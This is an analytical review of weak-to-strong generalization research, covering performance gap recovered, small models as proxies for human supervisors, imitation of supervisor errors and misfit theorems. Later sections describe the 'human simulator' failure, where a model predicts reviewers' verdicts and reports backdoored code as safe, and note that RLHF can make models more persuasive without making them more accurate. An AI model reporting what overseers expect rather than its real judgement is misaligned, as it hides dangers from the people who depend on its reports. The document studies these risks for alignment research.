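One reply is that the ceiling doesn't have to be a maximum. Comparing students by PGR might only require two fixed points, just as a thermometer can use 100 degrees as a reference point even though water can get hotter.

For comparisons on a single task with the same pair of models, this is right. If two training methods produce students *A* and *B*, then

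PGR of A / PGR of B = (A − w) / (B − w)

A researcher choosing between two methods on one dataset can use an imperfect ceiling, because the ceiling cancels out of the comparison. With any ceiling above the supervisor's score, the methods rank in the same order, and a method that gains twice as many points over the supervisor as the other has twice the PGR.

When researchers average performance gap recovered (PGR) over several tasks, the ceilings can change which method ranks higher, because each ceiling affects how much its task counts. Suppose the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 30 points on one task and 4 on another. Method A gains six points on the first task and nothing on the second, so its average PGR is 0.1. Method B gains nothing on the first and one point on the second, so its average is 0.125. Method B ranks higher even though its total gain is one point and A's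 is six. If the second task's ceiling were two points higher, B's average would fall to about 0.083 and A would rank higher.

Comparisons between students of different sizes have a similar problem, because each size has its own ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on the language tasks. Part of that rise could come from ceilings that are too low for the largest models, given how the team tuned its training settings. But the students used the same settings, so their scores might be too low as well.

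A change to the student's training can also require a new ceiling, as it did when Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra next-word training. Suppose the extra training raises a student's accuracy from 66% to 70% and the ceiling from 80% to 86%, while the supervisor's accuracy is 60%. The PGR rises from 0.3 to 0.38 if it is calculated with the new ceiling, but to 0.5 with the old one.

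A reference point also can't show how much ability is left to recover unless it is the true maximum.

Reporting several ceiling runs and the three scores behind each PGR would let readers see how much PGR depends on the ceiling. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, lowering the ceiling by one point would raise the best student's PGR from 120% to 147%, and raising it by one point would reduce the PGR to 102%. The plain student's PGR would stay between 6% and 9%. The best student is clearly better than the plain one throughout this range, but a two-point difference in the ceiling's accuracy determines whether it just reaches the ceiling or passes it by almost half the gap.

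## Small models in the place of human supervisors

The other reference point in the PGR is the weak supervisor's score. It measures how often the small model is wrong, but a person could be wrong just as often about different things. If the person's mistakes affect the student differently, a PGR measured with a small model won't predict the result of human supervision, even if the ceiling is right.

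### What the small model assumes about people

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor makes mistakes mainly because it is too small to do the task well. Human supervisors have limited abilities too, but they can also misjudge things they are able to understand, for instance when someone persuades them to accept a wrong answer.

The small model has also been trained on correct answers to the same kind of question. In the chess experiment, it trained on 50,000 puzzles with their best first moves, including hard puzzles, before labelling another 50,000. Someone reviewing a superhuman system's code would have no such training, because nobody could supply the correct verdicts. This training probably also makes the small model's confidence more informative. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that labels given with 70%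 confidence were right about 70% of the time. A person who never learns whether their verdicts were right is much less likely to become calibrated.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several small models only on "human-level" labelled data, then combines their predictions to supervise a stronger model on harder data. These supervisors are closer to the position of human supervisors because they haven't seen correct answers to the hard questions, but they still fail in the ways that small models fail.

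The supervisor and student in the 2023 experiments also learned from the same pretraining data, whereas a human supervisor and a model would not. This matters less than it might seem, because EleutherAI's student still beat its supervisor even though the two came from different developers. A less similar supervisor might even help, since Goel and colleagues found that students gained somewhat more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes.

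### Why researchers use small models anyway

Small models label data faster and more cheaply than people. At one minute per puzzle, a person would need more than 800 hours to label 50,000 chess puzzles. With small models, researchers can also use any task that has an answer key, and they can change the gap in ability between supervisor and student by changing the supervisor's size. Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with supervisors of several sizes. With human supervisors, researchers could widen the gap only by finding a stronger model or a less able person.

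The results could also be useful today. If labels from a GPT-3-level model were enough to align GPT-4, developers could save on human labelling even if the method failed for superhuman systems.

These are good reasons to start with small models, and Burns and colleagues present their setup as something to improve on. But applying the results directly to people is risky. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* suggests that surpassing a weak model in these experiments could eventually mean exceeding human capabilities. That follows only if people's mistakes affect a student in much the same way as a small model's do.

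### How people's mistakes differ

People become less reliable as questions get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Rein and colleagues in which PhD holders and PhD students got up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong.

Small models, like humans, do worse on harder questions, but they may not find the same questions hard. Hase and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, with a measure based on how well models predict the answer, and they warn that the two may not correlate strongly. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier. Its judgements matched human difficulty ratings and small models' confidence better on maths than on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context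 may make them easier for a small model.

People can also be persuaded. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the student can't influence the supervisor's labels this way, because the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples that the student didn't write. In RLHF, people judge answers from the model being trained, so the model can learn which mistakes they miss. This may be the most serious difference, because the supervisor's error rate could rise during training.

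Many people also share the same misconceptions. TruthfulQA, which Wen and colleagues used to test truthfulness, consists of questions about common misconceptions. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that comparing several supervisors' answers reveals only how their errors differ, not the error they share. If five reviewers all overrate a program's safety by one point, their ratings look exactly like those of five accurate reviewers of a program that is one point safer. Telling the two cases apart requires some correct answers from another source.

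Methods that work well with small models could also fail with human supervisors who share misconceptions. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes a method that queries the supervisor several times to estimate which labels to trust. A person with a firm misconception would probably give the same wrong answer every time and look reliable. The paper acknowledges that annotators' biases and differences in expertise could cause problems that its method doesn't fully address.

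### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters by comparing six sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from the small model. They made the other five by flipping enough of the true labels to match the small model's error rate.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones the small model gets wrong |
| Random | Examples picked by chance |
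| Longest prompts | The longest examples |
| Shortest prompts | The shortest examples |
| Ceiling model unsure | The examples on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling model confidently right | The examples the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

They plot the resulting PGRs without listing the values, and write that generalization "can vary wildly" between the sets. The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling were the same in all six cases, so those two scores don't determine the student's score or the PGR.

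PGR could differ greatly depending on whether the label errors follow a pattern. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. If the errors are random, the student has no pattern of errors to learn, and with enough data it might reach 90%, for a PGR of 1. If all the errors are on the longest prompts, the student could learn to answer long prompts incorrectly. If it copied this pattern perfectly, it would score 70%, for a PGR of 0.

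The students' behaviour during training fits this explanation. With the small model's labels, they often improved at first and then began to pick up its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the students picked them up much faster. When the errors were random, the students often kept improving throughout training.

None of the five artificial sets is a realistic model of a person. Someone who can't follow a long yes-or-no question might guess and be right about half the time, but the longest-prompt labels are wrong on every affected question. Someone who erred only by guessing would have to guess on 60% of the questions to reach a 30% error rate. Burns and colleagues also say that random errors are very unlike the human errors researchers ultimately want to study.

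Random errors can do more harm than other errors. Wen and colleagues prompted pretrained Llama models with examples that had either labels the model had generated itself or equally accurate labels with random errors. The model-generated labels always produced substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels better fit the model's concept of a correct answer. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a finetuning dataset, so random errors have less chance to average out. Random errors did well in one experiment and badly in the other, but both show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful labels are.

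Li and Cai explain why this happens in a simplified setting, where the student is a linear model and the measure of error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student can represent some patterns and not others. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

student's error = ceiling's error + inherited part of the supervisor's error

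They describe two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the ceiling error is 2 and the supervisor error has two parts, of sizes 1 and 4. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

The PGR can be calculated from these errors by measuring how far the student has reduced the supervisor's error compared with the ceiling:

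(5 − 3) / (5 − 2) ≈ 0.67 and (5 − 6) / (5 − 2) ≈ −0.33

The student recovers two-thirds of the gap in the first case and does worse than its supervisor in the second. The equation doesn't apply exactly to a finetuned language model, which isn't linear, but it shows that the PGR can change sign while the supervisor's error and the ceiling stay the same.

If the type of error matters this much, choosing carefully which labels to remove should help a lot. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that learns which weak labels to trust. Students trained only on the trusted labels matched or nearly matched students trained on true labels in general knowledge, maths and chess puzzles, and sometimes did better. Burns and colleagues had less success with a simpler filter, which kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak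 labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer did at around 70% to 80%. The learned filter is promising, but it may not recognise human mistakes even if it recognises those of a small model.

### Supervisors who can label only easy cases

Filtering tends to remove hard questions, as Shi and colleagues found with their maths problems. Filtering that removed every hard question would model the human supervisor differently, as someone who labels easy cases correctly and doesn't label hard ones at all. In this setup, called easy-to-hard generalization, the student trains on the easy cases and researchers test it on the hard ones.

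In this setup, the labels are right but the training questions are easier than the ones that matter, whereas the usual weak-to-strong experiment uses representative questions with some wrong labels. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which setup is more relevant. Real supervision would probably involve both problems, because people don't always notice when a question is too hard for them.

Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Lichess rates each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when players fail to solve it. The researchers trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, with correct moves as labels. They compared these models with a zero-shot baseline, the same model without finetuning.

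Training on easy puzzles improved the average score across all test puzzles. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, however, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. The ratings measure difficulty imperfectly here, because they apply to the whole puzzle and the models only had to find the first move. Even so, the result suggests that correct labels on easy cases can help with somewhat harder ones without helping with the hardest, where people would most need help.

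Hase and colleagues got much better results on school and college questions. Their measure of success, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), resembles the PGR but starts from the strong model's zero-shot score instead of a weak supervisor's:

SGR = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

Here "easy" and "hard" are the scores of models trained on easy and hard questions, and every score comes from the same hard test. If the zero-shot model scores 50%, the one trained on easy questions 58%, and the one trained on hard questions 60%, the SGR is 80%.

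In one experiment, models were trained on science questions for grades 3 to 5 and tested on questions for grade 8. In others, they were trained on high-school questions and tested on college questions, or trained on maths problems with two or three steps and tested on problems with at least six. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. But on the hardest chess puzzles, it would be about zero or slightly negative, if training on hard puzzles beats the baseline.

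The difference may arise because the language models already knew much of the science and needed only a few examples to show them the task, and Hase and colleagues suggest something similar. They also found that easy training data could be better than hard data when the hard data cost more to collect or had more wrong labels. This is practical evidence for asking people to label only what they can judge. But people had already answered all the hard questions in these tests, and Hase and colleagues found that performance may begin to fall when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough.

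Later studies are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. They found that training on either easy or hard data did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty. They deliberately left human opinions out of the ratings, which makes the ratings more objective but the study less relevant to human supervision, where the limit is what people find hard.

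Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset contains a feature that the model represents more prominently than truth. They trained a linear probe on simple true-or-false statements about which number is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. They also tested several methods that used no labels.

- On maths solutions, the prompt sometimes indicated that a character agreed with one of the answers. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
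- On political statements, they asked whether each statement was factually correct. The predictions of nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.
- On computer commands, the easy-to-hard probe separated safe from malicious ones fairly well with Llama 3.1 70B, with a ROC AUC of 0.87. With the 8B version, it managed only 0.67.

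Canavan and colleagues' results show that correct labels on easy cases may not identify which feature of the hard cases matters. These results don't directly contradict Hase and colleagues', because Canavan and colleagues didn't test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods.

Training a model to judge answers may work better than training it to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that models trained to produce answers to easy tasks often fail on hard ones. It proposes training a verifier, a model that scores answers, on easy tasks, then using its scores to train another model on hard tasks. This helps only if the ability to judge answers carries over to hard tasks better than the ability to produce them.

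*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that progress in writing doesn't support the hope that training models on many tasks with checkable answers will also improve them on tasks that are hard to supervise. The paper's reason is that people can judge writing reliably, so direct feedback on writing better explains the progress. That argument seems right, because evidence for easy-to-hard generalization has to come from tasks on which the model received no good feedback.

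### Experiments with people

Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third graders supervise the strongest available models. Few experiments have used real people as weak supervisors, and no one seems to have published the full comparison with children or novices.

Wen and colleagues came closest with their task of guessing which blog post a man had written. On the 48 training pairs, the five annotators were right 53.8% of the time, hardly better than chance. The model did worse with these labels in its prompt than with true labels. But the labels were so few and so uninformative that this result is weak evidence of how a student would respond to more typical human mistakes.

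Wen and colleagues also compared human and model labels on Alpaca, the dataset of preferences between assistant responses. A Llama model trained on individual annotators' choices scored 65.5%, and one trained on GPT-4o's choices scored 65.2%. The gap is well within the margin of error, so replacing people with a model made little difference here. However, GPT-4o is a large model that had been trained on human feedback, so it may have learned the annotators' preferences. A small model finetuned on an answer key could behave quite differently.

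In a better test, novices would label a set of yes-or-no questions, and researchers would choose a small model that is equally accurate on the same questions. They could then train two copies of the same strong model, one on the novices' labels and one on the small model's, with the small model's probabilities rounded to yes or no. Since the supervisors' accuracy and the ceiling would be the same for both copies, a consistent difference in PGR would have to come from which questions the novices and the small model got wrong. Wen and colleagues' training set for TruthfulQA had 2,560 examples, which novices could label in about 21 hours at 30 seconds each.

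## Imitation of the supervisor's errors

A student that matched its weak labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect plain finetuning to produce this result with unlimited training data, at least if the student has the capacity to fit whatever pattern the labels contain. Their positive PGRs therefore depend on students not fully fitting the weak labels. A future model might fit them more closely, and then its PGR could fall even as its ceiling rose.

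### How much the students copied

A model usually overfits by memorizing examples it sees many times. A weak-to-strong student can also overfit to examples it sees only once, because it can learn which kinds of question its supervisor gets wrong and repeat those mistakes on new questions. The reward models trained for a single pass through their data. The student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout the pass when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the size gap was large, it often rose at first and began to fall well before the pass ended.

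To estimate how much imitating the supervisor's errors hurts performance, Burns and colleagues found the point in training at which each student scored best on the true labels. Stopping there instead of training to the end raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Choosing the stopping point with the weak labels, which doesn't require true labels, raised it by only about 5 points on the language tasks. The estimates may be slightly high, because the best of many noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

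In reward modelling, adding 5 points to a PGR of roughly 10% still leaves most of the performance gap unrecovered. Overfitting late in training is a problem there, but it can't be the main reason for the poor results. Students may also copy errors from the start of training, which early stopping would do little to prevent.

A more direct measure of copying is student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is *w*, and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on a share *r* of the questions the supervisor gets right and a share *e* of those it gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions,

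agreement = w·r + (1 − w)·e

student's accuracy = w·r + (1 − w)·(1 − e)

Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student repeats 90% of the supervisor's correct answers. If the student also repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors, it agrees with the supervisor on 78% of questions and scores 70%, for a PGR of 0.33. If it repeats only 30% of the errors, agreement drops to 66% and accuracy rises to 82%, for a PGR of 0.73.

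With plain finetuning, students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate on all three kinds of task, and this rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a student's mistakes were unrelated to its supervisor's, the two would agree on yes-or-no questions less often than the supervisor is right, so the students clearly shared some of their supervisors' errors.

A student can share its supervisor's error without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. The averages that Goel and colleagues report for their 12 pairs give a rough estimate of how much is copied. Their ceiling models never saw a weak label, yet they missed slightly over half of the questions that the supervisors got wrong, compared with about 60% for the students. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from hard questions, and only the difference of several percentage points looks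 like copying. Those students were trained with the confidence loss, which reduces copying, so the difference could be larger with plain finetuning.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. The trend held without early stopping and when they compared predicted probabilities instead of final answers. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty.

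Another explanation is that larger students can answer more questions correctly. A larger ceiling model, which is trained on true labels and never sees the weak ones, would also share fewer errors with a small supervisor. The falling agreement is good for accuracy, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse at imitation.

### Strengthening the student's own answers

The auxiliary confidence loss tries to reduce copying by making the student train partly on its own answers. Its formula is

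loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here *f* is the student's predicted probability of "yes", *f_w* is the supervisor's, and *f̂* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target. α is the weight on the student's rounded prediction. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

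The formula is equivalent to training on a mixed target, (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to "yes". Plain finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now reinforces "yes" even though the supervisor's label favours "no".

Once α passes 0.5, the target always favors the student's rounded answer, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students this happens after about 13% of training. After that, the weak labels mostly change how confident the student is, and most of their influence on its answers comes earlier. This should work well if a student has found roughly the right task by then and knows a lot about it. It would also explain why the loss slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable.

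The rounding also assumes that half the answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues chose a threshold for each batch so that exactly half of its examples counted as "yes", rather than rounding at 0.5. This prevents the student from becoming confident that every answer is "yes", and it suits their balanced datasets. Balancing the rounded labels this way made little difference for most datasets and model pairs but helped significantly in a few cases.

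Real supervision rarely comes with a known share of correct answers. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's own predictions, but these can be biased. If 1% of programs contained a backdoor and reviewers noticed only half of them, the threshold would label 0.5% of programs as dangerous. The loss would then strengthen the student's confidence that many of the other backdoored programs were safe.

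Three observations suggest that reduced copying was part of the reason why the confidence loss raised the PGR so much for the widest gap.

- Agreement fell mainly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.
- In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the supervisor it had trained on.
- For wide gaps, stopping at the best true-label score instead of by the weak labels now added only about 5 points of PGR, down from 15.

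Making the weak labels harder to copy did not by itself improve the students' accuracy. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the labels, students became worse at predicting their supervisors but no more accurate. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, brought no significant improvement either. The confidence loss probably helps because it gives the student a better target to fit, its own knowledge. EleutherAI got less certain results with the same loss on different models, which is a reason not to expect a similar jump everywhere.

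### When disagreement guarantees improvement

There is also a mathematical argument for why a student that fails to fit its supervisor should do better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the truth. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's the misfit, and they prove that

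student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof needs four assumptions.

- The student minimizes squared error.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that the average of any two functions in the set also belongs to it. This is true if researchers train only a final linear layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
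- The student finds the function in the set that best fits the weak labels across all possible examples, not just a sample.
- The set contains the truth.

The argument treats each function as a point and the error between two functions as the squared distance between them. The truth lies inside the student's set, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

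The theorem is consistent with the earlier point about perfect copying. If the student's set of functions also contained the supervisor's function, training would select it, and the misfit and the guaranteed gain would both be 0. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from the part of the supervisor's predictions that the student can't represent.

If the set contains the truth, the ceiling is perfect, because a strong model with unlimited true labels would have an error of 0. The PGR in the example would then be at least 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. Real ceilings are well short of perfect, so Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the strong model can only come close to the truth. This version adds terms to the bound on the student's error that grow with the square root of the ceiling's error. If the ceiling's error were just 0.01, these terms would come to at least 0.13 and raise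 the bound from 0.20 to at least 0.33, which is above the supervisor's error of 0.30.

A student could still improve in that case, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. In Li and Cai's example, a student with an imperfect ceiling does worse than its supervisor.

In Charikar and colleagues' simulations, the student's gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The match was looser on real data. They trained one strong model under eight different supervisors on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and the gain fell short of the misfit in all eight cases. On a dataset about solubility in water, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave a negative number for four of the eight supervisors, although an error can't be negative. The allowance for imperfect ceilings and limited data clearly matters in practice.

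Researchers can measure misfit without true labels, but they need some other reason to believe that the student is more accurate than its supervisor before they can treat a large misfit as a gain. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles in their simulations, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. When they gave the networks little pretraining data, the larger network turned out to be the worse one, and the misfit again measured a loss.

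### What later proofs relax

Most weak-to-strong tasks are classification, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy. It measures misfit by KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two sets of probabilities being compared. The guarantee requires putting the student's probabilities first, whereas ordinary finetuning puts the supervisor's first. The guarantee therefore applies to an unusual training method, not the one used to get the 2023 results.

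Mulgund and Pabbaraju also relax the convexity assumption by training a weighted average of many output layers, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of output layers grows. However, their main theorem still assumes that the strong model can represent the truth.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove a similar guarantee for the reversed measure. They then drop the assumption about the truth, but this adds a term that grows with the square root of the strong ceiling model's error. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the ceiling model is less accurate.

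They also prove that, in both orderings, a student's error can be lower than its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. A student that fits the weak labels very closely therefore can't improve much on its supervisor, however much it had learned beforehand.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the reversed losses beat the standard ones in most settings. They argue that this is because a reversed loss concentrates on answers the supervisor is confident about and pushes the student less to match the rest. Reversing the loss should help less when the supervisor is a person, because a person's confidence is probably less informative than a small model's.

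*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the strong model can represent the truth. Its inequality applies to the average over many possible training runs, not to any single pair of models. The inequality still has a leftover term, but the paper gives a formula for it. The term is zero when the student's predictions equal the average predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced that student.

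With squared error, the supervisors' average error of 0.30 given earlier splits into 0.10 from the variation of individual supervisors around their shared average and 0.20 from the error of that average. The student removes the variation but keeps the error of the average. For a form of linear regression, Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student approaches this ideal while the misfit stays above zero.

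This extension is probably the most useful one for thinking about human supervision, because it separates errors that average out across reviewers from errors that don't. If every reviewer underestimates the same risk, a student that perfectly matched their average would satisfy the theorem's condition and still underestimate the risk.

### Making the errors easy to copy

These arguments suggest that a student that could easily copy its supervisor would gain little. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes trained on a mid-sized model's internal activations on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first *k* features in the activations. Each student used those features and more, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the additional ones.

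The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then labelled another 13,000. The students barely improved on the supervisors, and agreed with them at a rate well above the supervisors' accuracy. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

The team then replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a 300-feature supervisor. A student with all the features filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it scored close to what that supervisor had scored before the noise.

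For finetuned language models, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's answer to the end of every prompt, in text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The opinion always matched the weak label, so the student could fit its training data just by repeating the opinion.

| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
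| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.2 is a gain of six points, and a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of less than a tenth of a point. Plain finetuning therefore lost almost all of its benefit. The average PGR with the confidence loss is also close to zero, but the results range widely, and several tasks show some real improvement.

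This is strong evidence that weak-to-strong generalization in these experiments depends on the supervisor being hard to imitate, because only the difficulty of imitation had changed. The supervisors were no less accurate than before, and the students had the same pretraining.

### A model that predicts what people would say

Future models may be able to imitate people without any help from the prompt, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people's judgements and misconceptions. In contrast, nobody pretrains a large model to predict the mistakes of a particular small one. Burns and colleagues therefore list imitation saliency as a way their analogy fails.

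The worst case is known as the "human simulator", an idea from a 2022 theoretical paper by Christiano and colleagues. Suppose people label programs as safe or dangerous, and a strong model trains on those labels. It could learn to report its own best judgement of each program or to predict what a human reviewer would say. The two strategies give the same answer when the reviewers are right. But if the reviewers miss a backdoor, a model that predicts their answer will say "safe" and match the label, while a model that reports its own judgement will say "dangerous" and be penalized in training. The data therefore favours the simulator on the examples where the model's extra knowledge would be valuable.

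The ceiling can't show whether this will happen, because a model trained on true labels has no human errors to copy, and its score doesn't indicate how well it could predict them. In the prompt test, the added opinion should hardly have lowered the ceiling, since a model trained on true labels would learn to disregard the opinion whenever it was wrong. Yet the PGR fell almost to zero. Two strong models that were equally good at a task could have identical ceilings, but Burns and colleagues expect the one better at imitating its supervisor to generalize worse under plain finetuning.

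The prompt test may exaggerate the danger. Reading a stated opinion is far easier than working out what a reviewer would think of a complicated program. Real reviewers' verdicts would also never be perfectly predictable, because people disagree with one another and make careless mistakes, and the probe experiment suggests that a student can filter out errors of that kind. The remaining concern is mistakes that many people make for the same reason, which are also the ones human writing is most likely to contain.

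The finding that larger students copied fewer errors offers only limited reassurance, because those errors came from small models and the trend could easily reverse for human errors. Researchers could test this directly by taking questions with known answers and comparing how well a strong model predicts people's wrong answers with how well it predicts those of a small model that is as accurate as the people. If it predicted people's wrong answers much better, PGRs measured with small supervisors would probably be too optimistic.

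The partial success of the confidence loss in the prompt test is more encouraging, because it shows that a student can sometimes improve even when copying the supervisor is trivial. But the average gain was tiny, and without true labels a developer couldn't tell which tasks the loss had helped with.

A more recent test by Canavan and colleagues, which used a character's opinion on maths solutions, suggests that a stated opinion can interfere with a model's use of its knowledge even when no flawed supervisor has taught the model to follow that opinion.

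## Pretraining exposure to the tested task

A strong student can also beat its supervisor because its pretraining data included examples of the task. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and this text includes many of the questions that researchers later use as tests, often with the answers. People supervising a superhuman system couldn't count on this, because nobody would have written down the answers to questions that are too hard for people.

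### How exposure changes the three scores

Exposure is most direct when the pretraining data contains the test items themselves, and a model can score well by remembering them. The data may instead contain near copies, such as the same question in different words. Probably most often, it contains human-level answers to other questions of the same kind. A model that has read thousands of science questions with their answers has learned a real skill, even if it never saw the tested ones, but it learned from examples of people doing the task.

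The student and the ceiling model start out as the same pretrained model, so exposure tends to raise both scores. The supervisor may gain less, because small models usually memorize less of what they read. Suppose exposure adds *b* points to the student and the ceiling and nothing to the supervisor:

PGR with exposure = (s + b − w) / (c + b − w)

The student is still *c* − *s* points short of the ceiling, but that is now a smaller share of the gap, so the PGR moves towards 1. If the supervisor also gained *b* points, the PGR would stay the same.

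In the invented scores below, the student and the ceiling are each 15 points higher. They also include the zero-shot baseline, which is the strong model's score from prompting alone.

| | Zero-shot | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student's gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without exposure | 55 | 60 | 66 | 75 | 0.40 | 11 |
| With exposure | 79 | 60 | 81 | 90 | 0.70 | 2 |

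With pretraining exposure to the task, the student closes 70% of the gap instead of 40%. But the strong model could already score 79% zero-shot, so the weak labels added only two points, compared with 11 without exposure. The zero-shot score is only a rough guide, since it can understate what a model knows if the prompt is poor, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't include it.

Pretraining exposure to the task need not count as cheating, because elicitation relies on knowledge that the strong model already has, and the model has to acquire that knowledge somewhere. But if today's student models succeed because their pretraining data included people's answers, their success may not carry over to a system whose most important knowledge came from another source.

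### Skill that nobody wrote down

Burns and colleagues argue that superhuman knowledge may be "latent", meaning that a system might acquire it through self-supervised or reinforcement learning without seeing anyone demonstrate it. They expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit, but present this only as an intuition.

The intuition has some basis. A model that learns to predict text in which answers follow questions gets direct practice at answering. A system could instead become a superhuman programmer because developers reward it whenever its code passes their tests. It might learn to distinguish safe code from dangerous code in ways that no person has described. That knowledge would affect the code it writes, but the system would have had no practice at using it to answer a reviewer's question.

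On the other hand, the system would use this knowledge all the time, which might make it easy to bring out. It would also have learned from other subjects what it means to answer a question correctly. It isn't obvious which consideration matters more.

The 2023 language tasks are very different from this case. Burns and colleagues think the pretraining data very likely contained questions similar to the simple science questions in SciQ. The data could have included other tasks from online forums or in slightly different wording. The researchers also conjecture that exposure helps prompting more than finetuning, which would explain why the zero-shot score rises most in the table above.

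The PGRs are partly consistent with this worry, since they were highest on the language tasks, which come from public datasets, and lowest on reward modelling, where OpenAI used private data. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, including how noisy their true labels are, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the tasks as an open question.

Pretraining exposure to a task doesn't guarantee a high PGR, and chess is an example. The pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The researchers wrote the puzzles in the same format. The models had therefore seen plenty of good human play, but the games didn't identify the best move in each position.

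This made the zero-shot baseline strong, and it improved with model size. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse at chess than a zero-shot model of the same size.

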